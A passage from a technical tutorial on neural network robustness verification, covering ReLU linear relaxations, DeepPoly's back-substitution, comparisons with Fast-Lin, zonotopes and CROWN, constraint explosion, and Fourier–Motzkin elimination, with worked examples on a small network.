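- x5 ≤ 1 + x2

The average of these two bounds is the triangle's bound, x5 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, so together they are stronger than it. For x6 = ReLU(x1 − x2), the formula gives x6 ≤ 1 + x1 and x6 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding x5 ≤ 1 + x2 and x6 ≤ 1 − x2 gives x7 ≤ 2, the true maximum, even though each inequality in the sum bounds only one ReLU.

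In larger networks this is harder to exploit. A neuron with ten inputs can need up to 1260 upper bounds, and the maximum number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues avoid listing them all with an algorithm that finds the most violated bound in time proportional to the number of inputs. In deeper layers, a neuron's inputs are outputs of other neurons, and bounding each input separately again ignores the relations between them.

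The triangle can give inexact bounds for a whole network even if the network has only one ReLU. Baader and colleagues show this in their 2023 paper with the maximum of two numbers, which a network can compute as max(p, q) = q + ReLU(p − q). For p and q in [0, 1], the difference p − q lies in [−1, 1], so the triangle gives ReLU(p − q) ≤ (p − q + 1)/2. Adding q gives an upper bound of (p + q + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at p = q = 1, while the true maximum is 1.

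Rewriting a network sometimes tightens the triangle's bounds. For example, the triangle is exact for the absolute value written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On [−1, 1], the two upper bounds are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1, the maximum of |x|. However, Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers has exact triangle bounds on every box.

Salman and colleagues note that in deeper networks, even with the best possible l and u for every neuron, the triangles describe a strictly larger set than the convex hull of the values the network can take. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that for some networks the bounds remain inexact even if the verifier replaces the separate triangles with the convex hull of each entire layer.

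## One lower and one upper linear bound per neuron

The triangle gives each unstable ReLU three linear inequalities, and finding the best bound they imply for a whole network requires solving a linear program. DeepPoly, the verifier that Singh and colleagues introduced along with the example network, keeps only the upper line and one lower line, so it can compute bounds by substituting expressions into one another. This is much faster than solving linear programs but usually less precise.

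### What DeepPoly stores

For each variable, such as x1 to x12 in the example network, DeepPoly stores:

- one lower and one upper linear bound, both written in terms of variables with smaller numbers
- an interval [l, u]

A network with n variables therefore has exactly 2n linear bounds, whereas a general polyhedron can have any number. Singh and colleagues dropped the triangle's third inequality because keeping it could make the number of bounds grow exponentially.

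A description a represents the set γ(a) of all points that satisfy its 2n linear bounds. Each variable's interval must contain every value that the variable takes in γ(a). Storing the intervals saves time because the ReLU rule needs only the endpoints l and u, so it takes constant time per neuron.

For a weighted sum, both linear bounds are the sum itself, so they are exact. For example, the bounds for x7 are x5 + x6 ≤ x7 ≤ x5 + x6. The bounds for stable ReLUs are also exact, so the linear bounds lose precision only at unstable ReLUs.

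### Choosing the lower line

For an unstable neuron with pre-activation x in [l, u] and output y, DeepPoly keeps the triangle's upper line, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l). As its lower bound it uses a line through the origin:

- y ≥ λx

The lower bound λx is sound for any λ between 0 and 1. The ReLU outputs 0 when x is negative and x when x is positive, and λx is never above that output. The triangle's two lower bounds are the cases λ = 0 and λ = 1, and DeepPoly always uses one of them.

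It picks the value of λ that leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper lines. With λ = 0, the region between the lines is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (u, 0) and (u, u). Its base is u − l and its height is u, so its area is u(u − l)/2. With λ = 1, the corners are (l, 0), (l, l) and (u, u). The vertical side at x = l has length −l, and the triangle extends u − l to the right of it, so the area is −l(u − l)/2.

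DeepPoly therefore uses λ = 0 when u ≤ −l and λ = 1 when u > −l. The bound y ≥ 0 fits better when most of the interval is negative, because the neuron is off there, and y ≥ x fits better when most of it is positive.

Values of λ between 0 and 1 can't reduce the area further. The vertical gap between the two lines is −λl at x = l and (1 − λ)u at x = u, so the area is (u − l)(−λl + (1 − λ)u)/2. This is linear in λ, so it is smallest at λ = 0 or λ = 1. If u = −l, the area is the same for every λ in this range.

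Dropping the third inequality at most doubles the area. Let m be the smaller and M the larger of −l and u. The triangle relaxation has area mM/2, and DeepPoly's shape has area m(m + M)/2, which is 1 + m/M times as large. This factor is 2 for a symmetric interval and close to 1 for an interval that barely crosses 0.

### Why the interval starts at l when λ = 1

With λ = 1, DeepPoly stores [l, u] as the output interval instead of [0, u], even though a ReLU never returns a negative number. The bound y ≥ x allows y = l at x = l, so [0, u] would leave out points in γ(a).

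Suppose a second ReLU, z = ReLU(y), followed immediately. If the stored lower end for y were 0, DeepPoly would classify this ReLU as stable and set z = y. But γ(a) contains points with y = l, which the second ReLU maps to z = 0, violating z = y. The transformer would be unsound because it would exclude points it has to keep.

No actual output of the network is negative here, so the problem comes from defining γ(a) by the linear bounds alone. If the definition also requires every variable to lie in its stored interval, 0 is a safe lower end. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhong, Ta et al., 2021) uses such a definition and stores 0 even when λ = 1.

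### Back-substitution

The remaining task is to turn linear bounds into numbers. DeepPoly does this by back-substitution. To find a lower bound on an expression such as x5 − x6, it proceeds as follows:

1. Replace each variable that has a positive coefficient with its lower linear bound, and each variable that has a negative coefficient with its upper linear bound.
2. Multiply out and add up the coefficients of each remaining variable.
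3. Repeat both steps, one layer at a time, until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Insert the lower end of an input's interval where its coefficient is positive, and the upper end where it is negative.

An upper bound works the same way with "lower" and "upper" exchanged. If L_j and U_j are the linear bounds of variable x_j, one round of replacement for a lower bound is:

c + Σ w_j·x_j ≥ c + Σ (max(0, w_j)·L_j + min(0, w_j)·U_j)

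Each replacement can only lower the right-hand side, so the number at the end is a valid lower bound. A variable's coefficients must be added up before the next replacement, because the sign of their sum determines which bound applies.

### The example, layer by layer

The pre-activations x3 and x4 both lie in [−2, 2]. The two areas are equal here, and in a tie DeepPoly uses λ = 0:

- 0 ≤ x5 ≤ x3/2 + 1
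- 0 ≤ x6 ≤ x4/2 + 1

Both coefficients in x7 = x5 + x6 are positive, so the upper bound on x7 uses both upper lines. This gives x7 ≤ x3/2 + x4/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3, the same bound the triangles gave. The lower bound is 0 + 0 = 0, so x7 lies in [0, 3]. The improvement over intervals comes entirely from writing x3 and x4 in terms of x1 and x2, which cancels x2. Inserting the upper ends of the intervals for x5 and x6, or for x3 and x4, gives a bound of 4.

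For x8 = x5 − x6, the coefficient of x6 is negative, so the upper bound on x8 uses the lower bound on x6, and vice versa. The upper bound is x3/2 + 1 − 0 = (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, which is at most 2. The lower bound is 0 − (x4/2 + 1) = −(x1 − x2)/2 − 1, which is at least −2.

Since x7 is never negative, its ReLU is stable and x9 = x7. The interval of x8 is [−2, 2], another tie, so 0 ≤ x10 ≤ x8/2 + 1. The upper bound on x11 = x9 + x10 + 1 then shows why the coefficients have to be added up at each layer:

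- x11 ≤ x7 + x8/2 + 2
- x11 ≤ (x5 + x6) + (x5 − x6)/2 + 2 = 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2
- x11 ≤ 0.75·x3 + 0.25·x4 + 4 = x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4 ≤ 5.5

The variable x6 enters with coefficient 1 through x7 and −1/2 through x8, and only the total of 1/2 matters.

The intervals for the two outputs are now [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. Subtracting them gives a lower bound of −1 on the margin, no better than with interval bounds alone. DeepPoly adds a variable x13 = x11 − x12 and bounds it by back-substitution too. This gives x13 = x7 + 1, which is at most x1 + 3 ≤ 4 and at least 1, and the positive lower bound proves the property.

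| Quantity | Intervals | DeepPoly | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x7 and x9 | [0, 4] | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
| x8 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x10 and x12 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | [1, 7] | [1, 5.5] | [1, 5] |
| x11 − x12 | [−1, 7] | [1, 4] | [1, 3] |

Intervals with a merged query also prove this property, so DeepPoly does better only on queries about x7 itself. For example, it can prove that x7 stays below 3.5, which intervals cannot. It cannot prove that x7 stays below 3, because its upper bound is exactly 3.

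The bound on x7 is 3 instead of 2 because the two upper lines are never tight at the same input. The line for x5 touches the ReLU where x3 is −2 or 2, at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) of the input square. The line for x6 touches its ReLU at the other two corners. The sum of the two lines, x1 + 2, is always at least 1 above x7.

In *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification*, Zelazny, Wu and colleagues (2022) call such a bound "detached" and repair it by measuring the smallest gap and subtracting it. For x7 the smallest gap is exactly 1, so the corrected bound is x7 ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, which is the true maximum. Their method, DeepMIP, bounds the gap with a mixed-integer solver, which can search over on/off choices. It runs the solver at every step of the back-substitution, which tightens the bounds but takes more time.

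### What back-substitution costs

Moving an expression back by one layer means multiplying a row of coefficients by a weight matrix. This takes about n_max² operations, where n_max is the largest number of variables in a layer. In a network with L layers, bounding one neuron takes on the order of n_max²·L operations, and bounding every neuron takes on the order of n_max³·L².

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, by Serre, Müller and colleagues, compares back-substitution with interval propagation, which takes on the order of n_max²·L operations for the whole network. For ten layers of 1000 neurons, that is roughly 10⁷ operations for intervals and 10¹¹ for back-substitution. The number of operations for back-substitution is large but still grows polynomially with network size. Neurons in the same layer don't depend on one another, so a computer can process them in parallel.

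Singh and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the computation. A verifier can back-substitute fully for only some neurons, or it can stop at an intermediate layer and insert the intervals stored there. In the example, stopping before the inputs would leave the upper bound on x7 at 4.

Substituting all the way back to the inputs doesn't always give the tightest bound. As Zelazny and colleagues explain, each replacement of a ReLU makes the expression looser, but the verifier can then evaluate it over a more exact set of values, so the resulting bound can be tighter or looser. Suppose x5 and x6 have λ = 1 and stored intervals of [0, 2], as in the version by Zhong and colleagues. At the layer of x5 and x6, the lower bound on x7 is 0. At the inputs it is 2·x1, which can be as low as −2. Zhong and colleagues therefore evaluate the bound at every layer and keep the best value.

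### Parallel lines: Fast-Lin and zonotopes

DeepPoly's main competitors in 2019 also used one lower and one upper line per ReLU, but with the same slope. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, presented one of them, Fast-Lin. For an unstable neuron it uses:

- ux/(u − l) ≤ y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

When λ = u/(u − l), the lower and upper lines are parallel. The vertical gap between them is −lu/(u − l), so over the interval's width of u − l they enclose an area of −lu, twice that of the triangle relaxation.

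Weng and colleagues chose parallel lines for speed. Because the lower and upper bounds have the same slope at every neuron, their coefficients remain equal back to the inputs and only the constants differ, so one set of matrix products is enough for both bounds. They also found that Fast-Lin computes the same bounds for each layer as the dual method of Wong and Kolter, although the two methods are derived very differently.

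The other approach uses zonotopes, which describe each variable as a constant plus a weighted sum of noise terms ε1, ε2 and so on, each ranging over [−1, 1]. Variables can share noise terms, so a zonotope can represent some of the relations between them that a box loses. In the example, x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2, so x3 = ε1 + ε2 and x4 = ε1 − ε2.

At an unstable ReLU, the verifier writes the output as a multiple of the pre-activation plus a constant and a new noise term. The new term can shift the output up or down by the same amount wherever x lies, so the lower and upper lines have to be parallel. A zonotope therefore cannot represent DeepPoly's shapes. With slope 1/2, the outputs in the example are:

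- x5 = (ε1 + ε2)/2 + 1/2 + ε3/2
- x6 = (ε1 − ε2)/2 + 1/2 + ε4/2

Their sum is x7 = 1 + ε1 + ε3/2 + ε4/2, which ranges over [−1, 3]. The upper bound is the same as DeepPoly's, but the lower bound is −1 instead of 0, so the ReLU after x7 now counts as unstable. Its lower line is x9 ≥ (3/4)·x7, so the margin x9 + 1 is at least 0.25. This still proves the property, but the guaranteed margin is smaller than DeepPoly's.

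AI2 and DeepZ, two verifiers from 2018, both use zonotopes. AI2 used general-purpose rules that ignored the structure of the ReLU, while DeepZ has a rule made for it. Singh and colleagues blame the general-purpose rules for AI2's slowness and imprecision. They also say that DeepZ is as precise as Fast-Lin on feedforward ReLU networks, even though the two techniques look very different.

The areas for two intervals show how the relaxations compare on a single neuron:

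| Relaxation | Area | x in [−2, 2] | x in [−1, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | u(u − l) | 8 | 12 |
| Upper line and y ≥ 0 | u(u − l)/2 | 4 | 6 |
| Upper line and y ≥ x | −l(u − l)/2 | 4 | 2 |
| Parallel lines | −l·u | 4 | 3 |
| Triangle relaxation | −l·u/2 | 2 | 1.5 |

DeepPoly's area is never larger than the area between parallel lines, because m(m + M)/2 is at most mM. The areas are equal when the interval is symmetric about zero, as it is for x3 and x4.

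### CROWN

A few months after Fast-Lin, much of the same team arrived at nearly the same scheme as DeepPoly. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which lets the lower and upper lines have different slopes. For a ReLU, CROWN uses λ = 1 when u ≥ −l and λ = 0 otherwise. This is DeepPoly's area rule except when u = −l, where DeepPoly uses λ = 0. CROWN also carries linear bounds back to the inputs with the same sign rule.

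The two papers differ more in presentation than in computation. Zhang and colleagues give explicit formulas for the bounds on a network's outputs and don't use abstract interpretation. Singh and colleagues define an abstract domain and prove that its abstract transformers are sound, even with floating-point rounding errors.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of choosing λ separately for each neuron. For each image, they searched for the largest perturbation at which a method could prove that the prediction would not change to a randomly chosen other class. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1024 neurons, this perturbation averaged 0.00823 with Fast-Lin and 0.00997 with CROWN when every pixel could change independently. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the averages were 0.00134 and 0.00169. Across these two networks and three ways of measuring a perturbation, CROWN's values were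 19% to 26% larger. CROWN took about twice as long because it computes separate coefficients for the lower and upper bounds.

Both methods fell well short of the exact answer. On an MNIST network with two layers of 20 neurons, Weng and colleagues could use the exact solver Reluplex to compute the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. It averaged 0.078, while Fast-Lin guaranteed only 0.031 and solving a linear program for each neuron guaranteed 0.032.

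### The 2019 experiments

Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, leaving out those that a network misclassified. Each pixel could change by at most ε on a scale from 0 to 1. They reported the share of images for which a verifier proved that the prediction stays the same.

On fully connected networks, DeepPoly verified the robustness of more images than DeepZ. On MNIST at ε = 0.01, it verified 69% of the images for a network with 1,810 hidden neurons, compared with 46% for DeepZ. For a network with 4,106 hidden neurons, the figures were 79% and 58%. DeepPoly was also up to 4 times faster on the first network and up to 2.5 times faster on the second. On three CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 0.001, it verified 65%, 53% and 84% of the images, compared with 42%, 33% and 64% for DeepZ.

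Part of this gain probably comes from having fewer unstable neurons. Singh and colleagues counted unstable neurons on two MNIST networks, and DeepPoly always left fewer than DeepZ did.

DeepPoly's developers also used it to prove robustness to rotation, which they believed to be a first. They took an image of a handwritten 3 and let each pixel change by up to 0.001 before rotating the image by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. A single box around all the rotated images was too loose for a proof, so they divided the range into 220 steps of half a degree, computed a tight box for each step, and ran DeepPoly on every box. The proof took about eight minutes.

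The results on convolutional networks were less favourable. In such a network, each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the previous layer. The table gives the results for two large convolutional networks, one for each dataset, with average running times in seconds:

| Dataset and ε | Proved by DeepZ | Proved by DeepPoly | Time, DeepZ | Time, DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 | 50 |
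| MNIST, 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 | 61 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 | 88 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 | 322 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 | 331 |

Singh and colleagues attribute the longer times to sparsity. Most coefficients in a convolutional layer are 0, and DeepZ's representation takes better advantage of this.

The second row contradicts their statement that DeepPoly was always more precise than its competitors in these tests. The difference of one percentage point is about one image, which is too small to show that DeepZ is the better verifier at ε = 0.2. But DeepZ must have verified at least one image that DeepPoly could not. The same happened at some perturbation sizes on smaller convolutional networks.

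The paper does not explain these exceptions. They all come from networks trained with DiffAI, which uses zonotope bounds. This training may have produced weights that suit DeepZ particularly well.

### Why a smaller area can give a looser bound

DeepPoly's rule minimises the area for one neuron at a time, but the final bound depends on how the lines of many neurons combine. The example network shows this even when the areas are equal. For x5 and x6, the choices λ = 0, λ = 1/2 and λ = 1 all give an area of 4. The corresponding lower bounds on x7 are 0, x1 and 2·x1. The table shows the lower bounds they give for three expressions:

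| Expression | True minimum | λ = 0 (DeepPoly) | λ = 1/2 (Fast-Lin, DeepZ) | λ = 1 (CROWN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x7 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| x7 − x1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| x7 − 2·x1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Each choice is exact for one expression and loose for the other two. Parallel lines prove that x7 is never less than x1, because x1 cancels. DeepPoly cannot prove this, and neither can any other combination of 0 and 1 for the two neurons.

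Choosing the smaller area can even make a proof fail. With CROWN's rule for ties, x7 has the interval [−2, 3], so the ReLU that follows it counts as unstable. For this ReLU, λ = 1 gives an area of 5 and λ = 0 gives 7.5, so the area rule selects λ = 1. The lower bound on the margin x9 + 1 is then x7 + 1, which is in turn bounded below by 2·x1 + 1, and this can be as low as −1. With λ = 0, x9 is at least 0, so the margin is at least 1. CROWN's published rule therefore fails to prove the property in the example, although using λ = 0 at this one neuron would be enough to prove it.

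The area measures the average gap between the lines over the whole interval, but a lower bound on the margin depends on the gap at the input where the substituted expression is smallest. Here that input is x1 = −1, where the line y = x is far below the ReLU. The area also gives equal weight to the lower and upper lines, even though back-substitution uses only one of them for each neuron, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient. The best λ therefore varies from query to query, and later verifiers optimise it.

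### Faster back-substitution

Later work has tried to avoid unnecessary back-substitution. GPUPoly, by Serre and colleagues, runs DeepPoly on graphics processors and first computes interval bounds for each neuron, which are quick to compute. If these show that the neuron is stable, the linear bounds on its ReLU are exact, and tighter bounds on its pre-activation would not change the result. In the example, intervals give [0, 4] for x7. Back-substitution would improve this to [0, 3], but x9 = x7 either way, so GPUPoly can skip it. For x8, intervals give [−2, 2], which does not show that the neuron is stable, so back-substitution is necessary.

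Serre and colleagues report that GPUPoly is as precise as DeepPoly and much faster on most networks. But on networks trained on attacked images, GPUPoly takes as long as DeepPoly, probably because interval bounds are too loose on these networks to show that many neurons are stable.

The L² factor in the running time becomes a serious problem for very deep networks. Zhong and colleagues report that DeepPoly, running on ordinary processors, needed about 40 hours to analyse a single image on ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers. Their verifier, BBPoly, divides the network into blocks of several layers and stores a summary of each block that expresses its outputs in terms of its inputs. Later back-substitutions can then skip over the block in one step. BBPoly can also stop back-substitution after a set number of steps and insert stored intervals. With these changes, analysing an image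 takes about an hour or less on networks with up to a million neurons.

The summaries lose some precision. If the first two layers of weighted sums in the example form a block, its summary bounds x7 and x8 separately, and the upper bound on x11 rises from 5.5 to 6. Layer-by-layer substitution could combine the two contributions of x6 into a single coefficient of 1/2, but the summary has already replaced x6 with its upper line in one place and its lower line in the other.

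Researchers define these methods one neuron at a time but need to run them on whole layers. In *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) built a compiler, Neuton, that converts the per-neuron definitions into code for whole layers. It stores coefficients in blocks that match the network's layers and leaves out empty blocks. Without this format and the compiler's other optimisations, the generated code was 30 times slower on average, and many runs crashed or timed out.

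The compiler makes it easier to test variants of DeepPoly. One new variant, SkipPoly, matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 networks tested and was at least as fast on half of them.

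## Why a second lower bound multiplies the constraints

DeepPoly drops one of the triangle's two lower bounds to avoid exponential growth. Singh and colleagues call this growth "state space explosion", but "constraint explosion" is more exact because the number of linear bounds on neurons is what grows.

### The argument step by step

Suppose a verifier wants linear bounds on a weighted sum of ReLU outputs, written in terms of the ReLUs' pre-activations.

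1. The output y of an unstable ReLU with pre-activation x has two lower bounds, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, and one upper bound.
2. To bound the sum from below, back-substitution uses a lower bound for each output with a positive weight and the upper bound for each output with a negative weight.
3. For every positive weight it can use either lower bound, whatever it used for the others. With p positive weights, this gives 2^p lower bounds on the sum. The negative weights add no choices.
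4. To bound the sum from above, the verifier needs lower bounds for the outputs with negative weights. With n negative weights, this gives 2^n upper bounds.

Only unstable neurons count towards p and n, since a stable ReLU has a single exact expression. A neuron with 100 unstable inputs, half of them with positive weights, can have 2^50 (about 10^15) lower bounds and as many upper bounds.

In the example network, x7 = x5 + x6 has two positive weights and therefore four lower bounds:

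- x5 ≥ 0 and x6 ≥ 0 give x7 ≥ 0.
- x5 ≥ x3 and x6 ≥ 0 give x7 ≥ x1 + x2.
- x5 ≥ 0 and x6 ≥ x4 give x7 ≥ x1 − x2.
- x5 ≥ x3 and x6 ≥ x4 give x7 ≥ 2·x1.

x7 still has only one upper bound, x7 ≤ x1 + 2. The difference x8 = x5 − x6 has one positive and one negative weight, so it gets two lower and two upper bounds.

### What the extra bounds are worth

All four lower bounds on x7 are useful because each is the largest at some input: 0 at (−1, 0), x1 + x2 at (0, 1), x1 − x2 at (0, −1) and 2·x1 at (1, 0). At every input, the largest of the four equals x7, because a ReLU returns the larger of 0 and its pre-activation.

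With all four lower bounds, a verifier can prove that x7 is never less than x1, which DeepPoly cannot do. Subtracting x1 from each bound gives −x1, x2, −x2 and x1 as lower bounds on x7 − x1. Since x2 and −x2 can't both be negative, at least one of these four is 0 or more at every input.

However, each of the four expressions has a minimum of −1 over the input square. A verifier that evaluates them one at a time and keeps the best result gets −1, and the proof fails. Baader and colleagues therefore define the numerical lower bound as the minimum, over the input box, of the largest of the linear bounds. Computing this takes more work than DeepPoly's method, which inserts the ends of the input intervals into a single expression.

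### Growth with depth

The paragraph by Singh and colleagues covers one layer, but the bounds multiply again in each later layer. In a network with w neurons per layer and only positive weights, if each pre-activation has N lower bounds in terms of the network's inputs, each ReLU output has N + 1, because the ReLU adds the bound 0. Each pre-activation in the next layer is a weighted sum of w such outputs, whose bounds can be combined in (N + 1)^w ways. In the first layer, N = 1, because the pre-activations are weighted sums of the inputs.

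For w = 2, the numbers are 1, 4, 25 and 676. For w = 10, the first step gives 1024 and the second gives 1025^10, which is more than 10^30.

If the weights have both signs, the upper bounds multiply too. If each pre-activation has L lower bounds and U upper bounds, a sum with p positive and n negative weights has (L + 1)^p · U^n lower bounds and U^p · (L + 1)^n upper bounds.

These numbers are for the worst case, in which every ReLU is unstable. If the weights are positive, this requires negative biases, because the weighted sum of ReLU outputs is never negative on its own. In the example, x7 has a bias of 0, so its ReLU is stable and x9 has the same four lower bounds as x7 instead of five.

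The numbers also include redundant bounds, which follow from the others. Suppose the example had a second hidden layer with positive weights and two unstable neurons, followed by a third layer. A third-layer pre-activation would have 25 lower bounds. Some of them use x5 ≥ 0 in the bound for one second-layer neuron and x5 ≥ x3 in the bound for the other. At any input, one choice is at least as tight in both places, so a bound that mixes them is never tighter than the better of the two unmixed bounds. Removing all bounds that mix choices for x5 or x6 leaves 13 of the 25.

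DeepPoly's back-substitution would not produce the mixed bounds at all, because it adds up the coefficients of x5 before it replaces x5. If it kept both lower bounds, it would make at most one choice per ReLU. The table compares the two ways of counting, for one pre-activation in each layer:

| Layer | w = 2, all combinations | w = 2, one choice per ReLU | w = 10, all combinations | w = 10, one choice per ReLU |
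|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 1024 | 1024 |
| Third | 25 | at most 16 | about 10^30 | at most 10^6 |
| Fourth | 676 | at most 64 | about 10^301 | at most 10^9 |

(The last column is rounded from 2^20 and 2^30.)

After k steps, there are at least 2^(w^k) combinations, but most of the resulting bounds are redundant. If each ReLU uses only one of its two lower bounds, the number of combinations is at most 2^(wk), which grows much more slowly. This matches what Baader and colleagues say, that the triangle relaxation can lead to exponential growth with depth. Even 2^(wk) is far too large for a network with hundreds of unstable neurons.

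### Storing both bounds is cheap

Storing the second lower bound does not by itself cause this growth. Albarghouthi describes an analysis that keeps the whole triangle and stores one new variable and three inequalities for each unstable ReLU. Weighted sums add neither, because the analysis writes them as expressions in existing variables.

In the example, the list starts with the two inputs and their four bounds. The unstable neurons x3, x4 and x8 add three variables and nine inequalities, which makes 13 inequalities in five variables. A network with 10,000 unstable neurons would need 30,000 inequalities plus the bounds on its inputs. The list grows linearly with the number of unstable neurons, and a linear program can use it directly to find the smallest and largest value of any neuron in polynomial time.

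Singh and colleagues assume, without saying so, that the verifier rewrites a neuron's bounds in terms of earlier variables and keeps every resulting bound. This is reasonable for DeepPoly, which does rewrite its bounds this way. But the explosion comes from removing the intermediate neurons from the inequalities, which a verifier that solves linear programs never has to do.

### Fourier–Motzkin elimination

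The standard method for removing variables from linear inequalities is Fourier–Motzkin elimination. Joseph Fourier proposed it in 1826 and Theodore Motzkin rediscovered it in 1936. It removes one variable at a time and leaves a system that the remaining variables satisfy exactly when some value of the removed variable completes them to a solution of the old system. To remove y:

1. Solve every inequality that contains y for y. Each one becomes either a lower or an upper bound on y.
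2. For each pair of a lower and an upper bound, write the new inequality "lower bound ≤ upper bound".
3. Keep the inequalities that don't contain y, and discard the ones that do.

This is correct because a suitable *y* exists exactly when the largest lower bound is at most the smallest upper bound, which means every lower bound is at most every upper bound. If *a* inequalities bound *y* from below and *b* bound it from above, the method replaces these *a* + *b* inequalities with *a*·*b* new ones.

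Applied to the triangles for x5 and x6, it gives the four lower bounds on x7 again. Since x7 = x5 + x6, x6 can be written as x7 − x5, which leaves only x5 to remove. Solving the six triangle inequalities for x5 gives:

- lower bounds on x5: 0, x3 and x7 − x4/2 − 1
- upper bounds on x5: x3/2 + 1, x7 and x7 − x4

The nine pairs give nine inequalities. Four are lower bounds on x7, namely 0, x3, x4 and x3 + x4. One is the upper bound x7 ≤ x3/2 + x4/2 + 2. The other four restrict x3 and x4 to values between −2 and 2.

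For a sum of p unstable ReLUs with positive weights, the same process turns 3p inequalities into 2^p + 2p + 1. For p = 20, it turns 60 inequalities into 1,048,617. If the pre-activations can vary independently, none of these is redundant, so no elimination algorithm could shorten the list.

Repeated elimination can be much worse. Khanna (2026) explains in *Accelerating Fourier–Motzkin elimination* that one step can turn m inequalities into m²/4 when half are lower bounds and half are upper bounds. After d steps, the limit is 4(m/4)^(2^d), provided m is at least 4. With 8 inequalities at the start, the limits after one, two and three steps are 16, 64 and 1024.

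Most of these inequalities are redundant. Khanna proves that, after removing d variables, the result can always be described by inequalities that each combine at most d + 1 of the original ones. With 8 original inequalities and d = 3, that gives at most 162 inequalities instead of 1024. In general, the number of necessary inequalities grows at most exponentially in d, while the method can produce a doubly exponential number. *Complexity Estimates for Fourier-Motzkin Elimination* (2018) also concludes that most of the output is redundant, based on a known limit on how many faces the result can have.

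A verifier could remove redundant inequalities after each step, but finding them takes extra computation. One exact test solves a linear program for each inequality to check whether the others imply it, and each linear program involves the whole current system. Imbert's test takes less computation because it uses only the number of original inequalities that went into each new one, but it finds only some of the redundant inequalities.

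Khanna also shows that running the fast test and then the exact one after every step can delete inequalities that are still needed. In his example with four inequalities, the exact test deletes one because two others imply it. The next elimination step combines those two and produces the same inequality again, but the fast test then deletes it because it was derived from too many original inequalities. No inequalities remain, although the correct result is a half-plane. Resetting the fast test's records after each exact test solves the problem. In a verifier, this mistake would reduce precision but not soundness, since deleting an inequality can only enlarge the set that the inequalities describe.

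Even with these tests, elimination is practical only for small systems. Khanna describes standard elimination as very computationally demanding and often intractable for a system of several hundred inequalities from which 112 of 127 variables must be removed. By comparison, one of the smaller MNIST networks in the DeepPoly experiments had 1,810 hidden neurons.

### The general polyhedra domain

Researchers had the same problem with ordinary programs long before anyone applied abstract interpretation to neural networks. *Automatic discovery of linear restraints among variables of a program* (Cousot and Halbwachs, 1978) introduced the polyhedra domain, which can represent any set that a finite list of linear inequalities describes. The list can be any length, and each inequality can involve any number of variables.

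This domain can be more precise than the triangle relaxation. It can treat a ReLU as a program branch in which y is 0 if x is negative and y is x otherwise. It computes a polyhedron for each branch and takes their convex hull. In the example, this gives the same tighter bounds on x5 and x6 that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derived, and therefore the true maximum of x7.

The convex hull of two polyhedra is difficult to compute from their inequalities but easy from their corners, since it needs only the two sets of corners. The reverse is true for intersections, so implementations often store both descriptions and convert between them.

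The two descriptions can differ enormously in size. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces, one for each end of each interval, but 2^n corners. For an MNIST image with a small change allowed at every pixel, the input box has 1,568 faces and 2^784 corners, so an analysis that lists the corners would fail before it reached the first layer.

Miné writes in *The Octagon Abstract Domain* that polyhedra in practice need memory exponential in the number of variables, while intervals need only linear memory. Singh and colleagues reject general polyhedra for neural networks for a similar reason, since the analysis would have to handle thousands of neurons.

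### Restricting the form or the number of constraints

One way to prevent the explosion is to allow only constraints of a fixed form. *A New Numerical Abstract Domain Based on Difference-Bound Matrices* introduced a domain, now known as zones, that stores constraints of the form x − y ≤ c and bounds on single variables. Octagons, which Miné developed from zones, allow ±x ± y ≤ c. They are so named because such a set has at most eight edges in two dimensions.

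Both domains need only one constant c for each combination of variables and signs. If an analysis derives x − y ≤ 5 and later x − y ≤ 3, it keeps the 3 and discards the 5. The number of constraints therefore grows at most on the order of n², and the main operations take time on the order of n³. *A Few Graph-Based Relational Numerical Abstract Domains* uses the term "weakly relational" for domains like these, whose precision and computing requirements lie between those of intervals and polyhedra.

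DeepPoly restricts the number of constraints per variable instead of their form.

| Domain | Constraints it can store | Maximum number for n variables |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | bounds on one variable | 2n |
| Zones | x − y ≤ c, and bounds on one variable | order of n² |
| Octagons | ±x ± y ≤ c, and bounds on one variable | order of n² |
| DeepPoly | bounds on each variable in terms of earlier ones | 2n, plus an interval for each variable |
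| General polyhedra | any linear inequality | no limit |

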